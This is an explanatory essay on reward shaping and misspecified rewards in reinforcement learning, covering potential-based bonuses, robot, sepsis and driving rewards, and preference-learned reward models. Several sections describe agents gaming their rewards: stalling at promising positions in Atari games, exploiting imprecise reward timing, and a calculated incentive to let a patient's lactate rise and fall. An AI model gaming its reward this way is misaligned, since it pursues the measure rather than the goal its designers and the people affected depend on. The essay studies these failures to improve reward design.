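The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the agent counts reward that comes one step later. With γ = 1 it does not discount at all, and the bonus is simply the change in potential. Around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With a discount, the terms cancel along the whole path instead. The second bonus counts γ times as much as the first, the third γ² times as much, and so on:

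[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As the number of steps T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore changes the score of every policy from a given start by the same amount, without changing their ranking. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters because real training seldom finds an optimal policy.

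### The three-state model again

We can add such a bonus to the true reward in the three-state model, with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 as before. As the potential, take value itself: 0 in the common state, 16.76 at the instrumental goal and 18.88 at the terminal goal. When the proxy pays this same quantity at every step, the agent stays at the instrumental goal forever. When it pays only the changes, the result is quite different:

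| State | Action | True reward | Average bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | move | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Common state | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | move | −1 | 2.12 | 1.12 |
| Instrumental goal | stay | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Terminal goal | either | 20 | −18.88 | 1.12 |

(The bonus for reaching the instrumental goal is 16.76, but the agent gets there only once in fifteen attempts, so the average is 1.12 per attempt.)

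Staying at the instrumental goal does not change the potential, so the agent earns no bonus and loses 1 per step there, just as it does under the true reward. This removes the trap, as any other potential would, because staying never earns a bonus and the bonuses around the full circuit always cancel.

Value is an especially good potential because it makes the task easy to learn. Every correct action in the table immediately earns 1.12, the highest average reward possible in this world, and every mistake earns less. The agent can find the right action from the next reward alone, without working out which earlier moves led to the 20 points. Klassen reaches the same conclusion from the theory and suggests using an estimate of value as the potential.

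Nobody knows the true values in advance, but a rough guess can be enough. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent must cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It loses 1 point per step, and a fifth of its moves go in a random direction. A designer might guess that each move makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so a square ten steps from the goal gets a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5. In a harder version, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag. This rewards subgoals safely because the agent cannot collect the same flag twice. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can shorten training substantially.

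Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why the method is safe. Many learning programs estimate how good each action is in each state and correct those estimates with experience. Wiewiora proved that a program that receives the bonus makes the same corrections throughout training as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The bonus therefore works like a first guess about value, and using it amounts to following Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the initial estimates.

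### Where the guarantee stops

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also shows that any added reward that does not come from a potential may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. This means that for any such bonus, somebody could construct an environment in which it does harm, though it may well be harmless in the task at hand. *Reward Shaping*, a set of notes on the theory, adds that the proof makes an assumption about how the environment can move between states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out, for each particular task, all the changes to the reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

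The cancellation also depends on how a run ends. After T steps without discounting, the bonuses add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so an agent whose run stops at a promising state keeps the bonus for reaching it. Suppose the designer of the three-state world doubles the potential, to 33.5 at the instrumental goal and 37.8 at the terminal goal. This makes no difference in an endless run. But suppose the agent is at the instrumental goal with two moves left. If it goes on, it earns −1 and then 20 in true reward, but it ends in the common state and loses the 33.5 it had gained in potential, for a total of −14.5. If it stays, its total is −2, so it stays, even though going on would bring 21 more points of true reward.

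The usual remedy is to count the potential as zero when the run ends, wherever the agent is. The agent then gives back the 33.5 points in either case, so continuing is again better by 21 points. Klassen's bicycle works without this remedy only because all its runs end at the same place.

A potential that changes during training can also break the cancellation. Suppose an agent receives 5 points on arriving at a state, and the designer then lowers the state's potential to 3. The agent loses only 3 points when it leaves, so it gains 2 points from the round trip. The 1999 theorem, like the results Porteus published in 1975, covers only fixed potentials. *Reward Shaping* credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with the extension to changing potentials. The extension records what the agent received on arrival and subtracts exactly that amount on departure.

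People often cannot express their advice as a potential. An engineer may want a robot to turn smoothly or lift its feet, and neither is a matter of being in a better place. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a method that converts any reward function the engineer writes into a potential, which it learns and updates during training. They claimed that the guarantee still applies, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method can change the best policy.

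None of this helps if the designer's original reward is wrong, because the bonus preserves whichever policies are best under that reward.

### What engineers write for robots now

Robot engineers still write rewards by hand as sums of many small terms, and some now ask language models to write the reward code. Nobody seems to have counted how often either kind of reward includes a progress term that fails the loop test, or compared the results of training. Published reward functions show what engineers tend to write, and many of them avoid the flaw in the bicycle's reward.

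*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) describes a humanoid robot called Bez that learns to walk to a given spot. Its main reward is its velocity toward the spot, which is negative when Bez walks away. Without discounting, this reward adds up over a run to how much closer Bez has come to the spot, so walking in a full circle earns zero in total. The rover in *RL STaR Platform* (2020) likewise gains reward for approaching its current waypoint and loses reward for moving away.

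Other terms do fail the test. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a player gets 1,000 points for a goal, 0.05 times its speed towards the ball and 0.1 times its forward speed. It could repeatedly kick the ball away and chase it for a positive total reward, because it gains points for moving towards the ball and loses none when the ball rolls away. But a player that chases at one metre per second earns at most 0.15 points a step from these two terms, so it would need about 6,700 steps to match one goal. Unless goals are rarer than that, scoring earns more, and a player that is trying to score also earns the points for running.

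*Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) rewards a robot for getting closer to the goal and for turning towards it. Further terms reward smooth acceleration and driving forward when the robot faces the goal, and penalise wobbling near it. The paper acknowledges that these further terms are not strictly potential-based. Close to the goal, the robot is also controlled by mechanisms outside the reward: a brake slows its turning during training, and a hard limit stops its turning altogether in evaluation. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it makes the robot's good behaviour near the goal poor evidence that the reward is sound.

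*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition to make a simulated skeleton with a prosthetic leg walk at a requested speed. The original reward hardly penalised standing still, and one team's agents learned to do just that. The team increased that penalty and added others, such as for stiff knees and crossed legs. It used only penalties because agents in its trials with positive rewards had pursued what it called "fake rewards".

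Penalties cannot make a worthless loop rewarding, but if every step loses points, an agent that can end the run by falling over may score highest by falling at once. The team's reward guarded against this by giving 10 points a step for walking at the right speed and never taking away more than 9 in extra penalties. A skeleton at the right speed therefore always earned at least 1 point a step, however awkwardly it moved, while standing still earned slightly less than zero.

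For some robots the loop is the task, so a positive total reward around it is not a fault. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the rewards for a robot that rides a bicycle and performs tricks on it. When driving, the robot earns reward for keeping to a set speed and rate of turning, plus a constant 2 points for as long as it keeps going. It also earns reward for upright posture, but none of the driving rewards depends on a destination. If the engineers set a steady rate of turning, this bicycle should ride in circles too, because circling is then its task.

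## Do rewards used in medicine and driving count signs of progress as success?

A patient in intensive care may live or die days after the most important decisions, and a car reaches its destination only at the end of the drive. Rewarding only these outcomes would give a reinforcement learning system little feedback. Many researchers instead reward things that usually go with success, such as a better blood test result or keeping the car in the middle of its lane.

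### Two rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection in which the organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, but they also have to decide repeatedly how much fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They disagree on the best doses, so several groups have tried to learn them from hospital records.

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues rewarded an agent only for patient survival. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the agent receives 100 points if the patient is alive 90 days after sepsis began, loses 100 if the patient has died, and gets no intermediate reward. Riachi and colleagues think such a reward is harder to get wrong than one with more parts. But an agent needs more data to learn from it, and the reward leaves out other things that matter to a hospital,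 such as the length and cost of the stay.

A year earlier, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had added two signs of progress. One is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which sums up how badly a patient's organs are failing. The other is the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when the tissues get too little oxygen. For every four hours of treatment, the agent receives the sum of three terms:

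- −0.025 if the SOFA score has not changed and is above zero
- −0.125 × (change in SOFA score)
- −2 × tanh(change in lactate)

At the end it receives 15 points if the patient survived intensive care and loses 15 if not.

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged but stays between −1 and 1, so a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points. Raghu and colleagues chose it because the largest changes in lactate were much bigger than the average change, and they did not want the rewards along the way to outweigh the reward for survival. They state that their objective is survival and treat the two measurements as indicators of health. Their reward is therefore conflated in the informal sense, because the agent earns points when a patient's prospects improve.

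### A profit on getting worse

If the SOFA score rises by 3 and later falls by 3, the second term adds up to zero. The lactate term does not cancel in this way, because tanh shrinks large changes more than small ones. Suppose that a patient's lactate rises by 2 in one four-hour step and then falls by 1 in each of the next two:

| Step | Change in lactate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −2 × 0.964 = −1.93 |
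| Second | −1 | +2 × 0.762 = +1.52 |
| Third | −1 | +2 × 0.762 = +1.52 |
| Total | 0 | +1.12 |

After twelve hours, the patient's lactate has returned to its starting level and the agent has gained 1.12 points, or 1.04 if the SOFA score stays constant and above zero throughout. The agent gains more when the rise is sharper. If lactate rises by 6 at once and then falls by 1 six times, the agent gains about 7 points. It loses points if lactate rises slowly and then falls suddenly.

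This is a positive loop like the bicycle's. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so, ignoring discounting, a gain of 1.04 points outweighs any increase in the risk of death smaller than about 3.5 percentage points. An agent that maximised the reward would let a patient deteriorate sharply and recover slowly whenever doing so raised the risk of death by less than that.

The formula also distorts the reward for patients who only get better. A fall of 2 earns 1.93 if it happens in one step but 3.05 if it is spread over two. The agent therefore scores higher with the slower of two treatments that end equally well.

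Raghu and colleagues report no agent that learned to cycle lactate. The cycle is an incentive found by calculation.

### What hospital records hide

Raghu and colleagues trained their agent on the records of 17,898 patients and never let it treat anyone. It could learn only from treatments that doctors had given, and doctors do not try to raise a patient's lactate. It could choose only among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Each record spans at most 72 hours, from a day before the diagnosis to two days after the onset, which leaves room for at most six cycles, worth about 6 points.

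These limits make the exploit unlikely but do not rule it out. The learning method pieces together parts of different patients' histories, so it could in principle join a rise in one record to a fall in another. Riachi and colleagues also warn that agents trained on fixed records tend to overestimate the value of treatments missing from those records. Such an agent can't correct its estimate by trying the treatment, as an agent in a simulator would.

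If the agent learned something harmful, it would also be hard to detect from the records. Raghu and colleagues checked their policy by comparing its doses with the doctors' doses and looking at how often patients died when the two differed. Moderately ill patients died least often when the doctor had given roughly what the agent recommended. The researchers found no such pattern among the sickest patients and advised against relying on the agent for them. This kind of comparison cannot show what would happen to a patient whose doctor followed the agent for three days.

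Researchers observed a different failure. According to Riachi and colleagues, the learned policy recommended lower doses of both fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients, who normally get more. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of such patients in the data. Gottesman and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the agent's training data included very sick patients who received aggressive treatment and scored badly, partly because the reward penalises high SOFA scores, but no such patients who went untreated.

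The penalty for SOFA scores seems too small to explain much of the under-treatment of the sickest patients. An unchanged score subtracts 0.025 from the reward at each step, whether the score is 1 or 20, while a death subtracts 15. The missing comparison matters more, and an agent rewarded only for survival would lack it too. The under-treatment is therefore poor evidence that rewarding signs of progress caused the harm.

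A simulator called GYMIC offers a better test, because an agent can try any action in it. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* describes GYMIC's reward, which has the same form, including the tanh of the change in lactate. The failure reported in the paper again came from the data. Some treatments appeared only a few times in the records and had always gone well, so in the simulator they became "silver bullets" that guaranteed recovery. An agent rewarded only for survival would have learned to use them too.

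### Sepsis rewards since then

Later studies still reward signs of progress, though the details vary. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reuses the formula and coefficients of Raghu and colleagues. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the lactate term but subtracts 0.1 points per step for every point on the SOFA score. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (2025) drops lactate and rewards only changes in the SOFA score, at 0.3 points each.

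| Reward | At the end | Lactate up 2, down 1, down 1, with the SOFA score steady at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues | ±100 | 0 |
| Raghu and colleagues | ±15 | +1.04 |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* | ±25 | −0.38 |
| *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* | ±50 | 0 |

So the net gain from a round trip in the score is easy to remove. In the 2022 version, the penalty for organ failure cancels it for any patient with a score of 4 or more. In the brain-injury study, the rewards for changes in the score cancel when it returns to its starting value, apart from a tiny effect of discounting. The agent does keep the points if the score ends lower than it started, but a ten-point improvement earns only 3 points, while the difference between survival and death is 100.

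Two papers from June 2026 also build the reward on the SOFA score. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the score suits step-by-step treatment better than an outcome that arrives only at the end. It also notes that the score's clinical definition counts the vasopressor dose as a sign of failing circulation. This is a fault in the measurement, as with the Lego blocks, because an agent can improve the score by giving less of the drug, whether or not the patient is any better.

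*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) removes lactate from the reward and instead sets a safety limit on it of 8.5 millimoles per litre. The agent earns no reward for lowering lactate, so it gains nothing by letting it rise first.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much the choice of reward changes the recommended treatment, using the records of 7,956 sepsis patients. They started with a reward for every fall in the predicted odds of death within 30 days, and compared it with longer-term rewards that combined survival time and the SOFA score at the end of the stay in varying proportions. They also varied the length of a time step, the description of the patient, the design of the network and the random numbers that start the training. The learned policy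 was sensitive to all of these choices. Since the random numbers alone could change the recommended treatment, a difference between policies trained on two rewards is weak evidence that the reward matters unless it is larger than the difference between two runs with the same reward.

### Short stays and taken pills

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, mentions two more signs of progress that a designer might reward, short hospital stays and adherence (taking a treatment as prescribed). A short stay usually means that the patient recovered quickly, but an agent can also shorten a stay by discharging the patient too early. Adherence helps the patient only if the treatment works. Zhao warns about what these rewards could encourage but doesn't report a system that behaved this way.

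A reward for adherence resembles the three-state model more closely than a reward based on lactate does. Taking a pill is a means to health in the strict sense, and a patient can do it every day for years, while a cure ends the treatment. Rewarding an app for each dose would give it no incentive to check whether the patient still needed the drug. A discharge is harder to repeat because it happens once per stay, though the hospital can record a second short stay if the patient comes back.

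In intensive care, survival also counts once per patient and the run then stops, so the first of Marklund and colleagues' two conditions loosely holds. The second is doubtful, because lactate can fall repeatedly only if it also rises repeatedly, and an agent that controls only fluids and vasopressors may not be able to make that happen. A doctor who saw lactate climbing would probably overrule the advice. But Zhao finds that the field consists mostly of policies developed and scored on past records, with few trials on patients, so doctors seldom get the chance. Zhao therefore wants every study to test, as a main analysis, how much its policy changes with the reward. If small changes to the reward produce very different treatments, Zhao concludes that the study has found a problem with how the reward is specified and has not identified the best policy.

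### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) systematically examined the rewards in 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive a car. They worked out the complete reward for ten of these, usually by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten papers had described its problem thoroughly. The rewards come from research papers and date from 2017 to 2020, so they are weak evidence about the software in cars on the road now.

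Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks. Four of them can show that a reward is faulty:

- Does it reward a way of driving instead of a result, without a guarantee that this is safe?
- Does it rank two drives differently from the way people would?
- Does it accept more risk than people would?
- Has an agent learned to exploit a loophole in it?

The other four are only warning signs: the reward leaves out something that matters, counts something twice, was designed by trial and error, or is incompletely described.

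On the first check, Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards scored how the agent drove, and two more arguably did. The agents earned points for passing other vehicles or keeping away from them, and lost points for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. These are sensible habits, but a good driver sometimes has to break them. For example, a penalty for every lane change discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 rewards closely. None of those eight papers separated the added reward from the true one or discussed whether it might change the best policy.

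For the second check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and under seven of them the crash scored higher. One of the seven comes from a racing game, where crashing matters less. Another comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. For a trip of one kilometre, Knox and colleagues calculated these scores:

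| | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |

The CARLA reward passes the loop test, because the agent loses a point for every metre it moves away from the goal. Its fault is that the crashed car keeps its 500 points for getting halfway when the run ends. The usual remedy, taking back the points for distance and speed at the end of the run, would leave the crashed car with −2 points, below the parked car. But the car that arrived would then have no points, because this reward gives points for progress and none for arriving.

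The two reward functions that ranked the parked car higher penalize time and don't reward distance or speed. The other seven depend on speed or distance at every step.

Those two rewards fail the third check, which asks how many crashes the agent may cause before it would do better to stay parked. One of them is for turning at a junction. A successful turn scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a crash scores −10.1. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and waiting are equally good when

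0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.83, or about five successful turns for every crash. The other reward is stricter, but even that one would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty can teach an agent that is just starting to learn never to move, which might justify a light one. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves, so that the final policy is trained on the right reward.

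### Does any of this trap a car?

Most of the faults in the audit do not fit the three-state model. A crash penalty that is too small, for example, gives the wrong weight to part of the goal. Rewarding overtaking looks more dangerous, because a car could drop back and pass the same vehicle again, but doing so would lower its total reward. The reward function gives 0.5 points per overtaking, minus 0.25 for each lane change, and up to 1 point per step for speed. At the 30 steps per second that Knox and colleagues assume, a car that slowed from 80 to 60 kilometres per hour would lose 15 points every second.

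A reward for keeping away from other vehicles could more easily encourage an agent to delay reaching its goal. In one of the audited papers, an agent with no other car within 20 metres earns 7.5 points a second for its distance from traffic, and reaching the goal earns 100 points and ends the run. Driving a kilometre at 60 kilometres per hour takes one minute and earns about 550 points, while driving it at 12 kilometres per hour takes five minutes and earns about 2,340. The agent also loses points for departing from a desired speed, but it can lower the desired speed itself. Even with the paper's discounting, the slow drive earns nearly twice as much as the fast one, because the agent keeps collecting points for a sign of good driving until it reaches the goal, which it can do only once. These totals are a calculation that extends the audit's figures to a slower car, and the audit does not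 mention a car that crawled.

Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the work they reviewed. The clearest fault that a system learned was mild. Jaritz and colleagues rewarded a racing car for staying near the centre of the track, and reported that this was partly why the car took slower lines through the course.

We may see nothing worse more because engineers fixed the worst problems than because they design good rewards. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove well enough. Anyone who saw a car go round in circles would have changed the reward before publishing it. But trial and error catches only the problems that appear during the adjusting. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams usually train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, and others may then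 use the same reward on roads where nobody has tested it.

Knox and colleagues also try to write a better reward for progress, but it too has a problem. Suppose a car earns a fraction of a point equal to the fraction of the route it has covered. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. They would rather use the service that cancels. The value of half a journey depends on what the passenger can do from there, and the car seldom has that information.

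## Why do reward models learned from human choices pay for promising positions?

The teams in the driving audit wrote a reward, watched the car and changed the reward until the car drove well enough. Engineers can instead have a program infer the reward from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this works for fairly complex tasks, by training agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots without giving them any reward function. Non-experts compared short clips covering less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

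A reward learned from human choices may contain a bonus for progress even though nobody added one. Marklund and colleagues cite the 2017 experiments as early evidence that the learned reward can reflect what people expect to happen next as well as what has already happened.

### From choices to a reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied nearly the same method to nine Atari games. After a first phase in which the agent imitates recordings of a human player, the method repeats four steps:

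1. The agent plays for a while, and the program picks pairs of clips at random from the recording. Each clip lasts 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds.
2. A person marks the clip she prefers, or marks the two as equally good. If she can't compare them, the program discards the pair.
3. The program adjusts a neural network, the *reward model*, so that the rewards it assigns to the frames of the clips account for her choices as well as possible.
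4. The agent trains on these rewards, and the cycle starts again.

A full run takes 50 million steps of play and 6,800 choices. Making those choices takes about nine hours at the pace Ibarz and colleagues report.

The third step needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is that only the total reward inside each clip matters. This total is the clip's *partial return*. For two clips A and B, the model assumes that

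probability of choosing A = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function. If the totals are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A is ahead by 1 she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is ahead by 3, 95 per cent. Training runs this backwards, looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Ibarz and colleagues compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, which likewise turn a list of wins and losses into a number for each player.

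### Where a clip leads

Van Roy gives a simple case where the assumption looks wrong. A robot moves around a grid, and the only reward is 1 point for reaching the treasure in the top right corner. In one clip the robot walks towards the treasure and in another it walks away, but it doesn't reach the treasure in either. Both partial returns are zero, so the model predicts that people will choose between the clips at random. Most people would surely choose the first clip.

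People can even prefer the clip with less reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car. In the first, the car is about to hit a brick wall at high speed when the clip ends. In the second, the car escapes the same kind of crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, while the scrape in the second is penalized.

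In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a different description of such choices, in which a person judges each clip by its *bootstrapped return*. This is the total reward in every state of the clip except the last, plus the value of the last state. Marklund and colleagues ask what happens if people choose by bootstrapped return while the program assumes they choose by partial return.

The answer is simplest for clips of a single step. Suppose two clips both start in state s₀, and one ends in s₁ and the other in s₁′. The person chooses the first with probability

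σ([r(s₀) + V(s₁)] − [r(s₀) + V(s₁′)]) = σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

The reward in the shared starting state cancels, and only the difference in value is left. The program explains the same choice by

σ([r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁)] − [r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁′)]) = σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′))

With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two probabilities equal. Since σ always rises with its argument, r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) must then equal V(s₁) − V(s₁′). Two states that never appear in the same comparison can be linked through others that do. If such chains link all the states, the fitted reward is the value function plus a constant. This is the paper's Theorem 2, and in the terms of the three-state model the degree of conflation is 1. (The paper's general formula for the fitted model omits the reward in a clip's last state. The proof includes it, and the result depends on that.)

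The theorem holds for whatever values the person assigns to states, even mistaken ones. If she wrongly believes that some state leads to success, the program records her belief as a reward for being in that state. Collecting more choices of the same kind only strengthens the evidence for that reward.

### The band again

In the three-state world, a fitted reward equal to value is enough to trap the agent at the instrumental goal. Theorem 3 says that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

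M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/15 the threshold is 1.08. A concert is worth giving only if it earns more than 1, the cost of the rehearsal, so almost any band with a reason to perform will rehearse forever. The threshold rises to 2.3 at ε = 1/2 and 14.3 at ε = 0.9. It grows without limit as ε approaches 1, which agrees with the earlier calculation that a band never gets stuck if it finds a booking at the first attempt.

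The theorem assumes an infinite number of choices, which at first seems to matter a great deal. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, being at the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than being in the common state. Someone comparing a day that brought a booking with a day that did not would therefore pick the day without one about once in 19 million choices. No real set of choices is large enough to measure a gap that wide. Ibarz and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem, because a person comparing 10 points with 11 gives the same answer as a person comparing 10 with 100.

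But the agent can get stuck even if the program learns the wrong size for the gap between rehearsing and waiting. If the program correctly learns that a concert day is worth 2.1 more than a rehearsal day, the agent gets stuck once the fitted reward for rehearsing is 0.14 higher than the one for waiting. People who chose the booking only 54 per cent of the time would produce a gap that large. A rough reward model, or one fitted to careless choices, would therefore get the agent stuck just as a perfect one would.

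### Longer clips

Real clips last longer than one step. Marklund and colleagues say, without proving it, that with longer clips the program recovers some mixture of reward and value, and that severe misalignment follows. The mixture arises because the person counts the reward in every state along the way but adds value only once, at the end, so reward matters more in longer clips.

One simple arrangement can be worked out exactly. Suppose people compare clips in which the band rehearses throughout with clips in which it waits throughout. They also compare clips of pure rehearsal with clips that end in a concert on the last day. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the program then fits these rewards, taking waiting as zero:

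| Days in each clip | Rehearsing throughout, as people judge it | Fitted reward per day of rehearsal | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.8 | 7.9 | rehearses forever |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.78 | rehearses forever |
| 15 | 2.8 | 0.18 | rehearses forever |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.11 | gives concerts |
| 25 | −7.2 | −0.29 | gives concerts |

Twenty-five days of rehearsal without a concert look bad even to someone who knows that a concert could come next. Longer clips can therefore remove the trap in a given world, but no clip length removes it in every world. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the agent would still keep rehearsing even if clips lasted 900 days. Clips must be long enough for the loss from lingering to exceed the value of the position, and 1.7-second clips of a video game seldom are.

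### On the ladder and under the window

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with two Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Their agent climbs to the top rung and stays there. In Private Eye the player has to catch a suspect who is hiding behind a window, and the agent walks left and right below it instead. (Sometimes it jumps and misses, which they attribute to a separate fault in the reward model.)

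The correct source for the ladder case is Ibarz and colleagues, because Montezuma's Revenge is one of three games they added to the set Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Van Roy's paper with Marklund and Infanger credits Ibarz and colleagues, but Van Roy elsewhere credits the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues don't describe the ladder or the window in their text, but they refer readers to videos of agents that had found loopholes in a reward model.

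The videos accompany an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch, with no further feedback. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed.

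The labels behind the frozen models almost certainly came from a program rather than from people. In most of the experiments, a program chose between clips by comparing the points scored in the game. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, and each game had only one run with human choices. Because the program counted only the points within each clip, its choices didn't take into account what was likely to happen next. These runs are therefore probably not a case of Theorem 2, with human foresight turned into reward.

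A reward model can learn to reward promising positions even when the annotator doesn't consider what happens after the clip. A choice between clips doesn't show which of the 25 frames brought the points. Suppose the agent picks up the key in the last frame of the preferred clip. The reward model can fit that choice by giving the last frame a reward of 1, or by giving 0.04 to every frame, including those in which the agent is still approaching the key. An agent trained on the second version can stand still just before the key and collect the same total reward in 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues similarly observe that the learned reward matches the true one only coarsely over short intervals, and that an agent can exploit the imprecise timing.

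The cases still show that an agent will stall at a promising position if its reward model rewards being there. But they are weak evidence that the model learned to reward that position because of people's foresight.

The two conditions also fit less well than Marklund and colleagues suggest. They say that completing the level ends the game, which makes the goal impossible to revisit. But Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent, so training was in effect one continuous game. The agent also discounted reward by 1 per cent per step, so a reward seven seconds away counted about a third as much as an immediate one. This discounting alone would make a small reward on the ladder attractive compared with a larger one several rooms away.

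### What human judges rewarded

The runs in which people made the choices provide better evidence. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, in effect asking them to judge by partial return. The contractors departed somewhat from this instruction by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this preference to help in games where progress is hard to find, but it produced "reward pits", in which the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour.

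In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, and the agent can do it far more often. Sometimes the agent could get more reward by letting the ball drop, because it could then get an easy hit when play restarted. This closely resembles the story of the soccer players who stayed beside the ball, but this result comes from a published experiment.

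In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died. Dying loses no points in that game, but it sets the player back. The agent became passive. The learned reward penalized poor prospects instead of rewarding good ones, with much the same result. But the contractors may have thought that a good player shouldn't die, in which case the penalty was part of their true reward. They also made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their choices, and such errors are unusually harmful in this game.

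In most of the games, agents trained on human choices scored about as well as those trained on synthetic choices. In Beamrider they scored better, which Ibarz and colleagues say was probably because people were rewarding useful steps. These comparisons are weak evidence, because there was only one human-labelled run for each combination of game and feedback schedule.

### When people keep watching

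Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. While the feedback continued, the score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, but later recovered. In their explanation, an agent that finds a loophole starts using it often, so it soon appears in the clips, the judge marks it down and the reward model changes. With the full schedule of synthetic choices and some automatic ones that favoured the human player's recordings, the agent averaged about 52,000 points in Private Eye and 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, so it had clearly got past the window and the ladder.

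This counter-finding suggests that the trap comes from stale reward models and that a few hours of extra attention will remove it. That is hard to reconcile with the reward pits, which appeared even though the contractors kept labelling new clips roughly every six hours throughout training.

The likely reason is that the two failures need different corrections. If a reward model rewards standing on the ladder by accident, it was trained on too few clips of an agent standing there. Further labelling adds such clips, and a judge who counts points will rank them below any in which the agent scores. But a judge who thinks the top of the ladder is a good place to be will keep approving of it, and can't tell from a 1.7-second clip whether the agent has just arrived or has been standing there for an hour.

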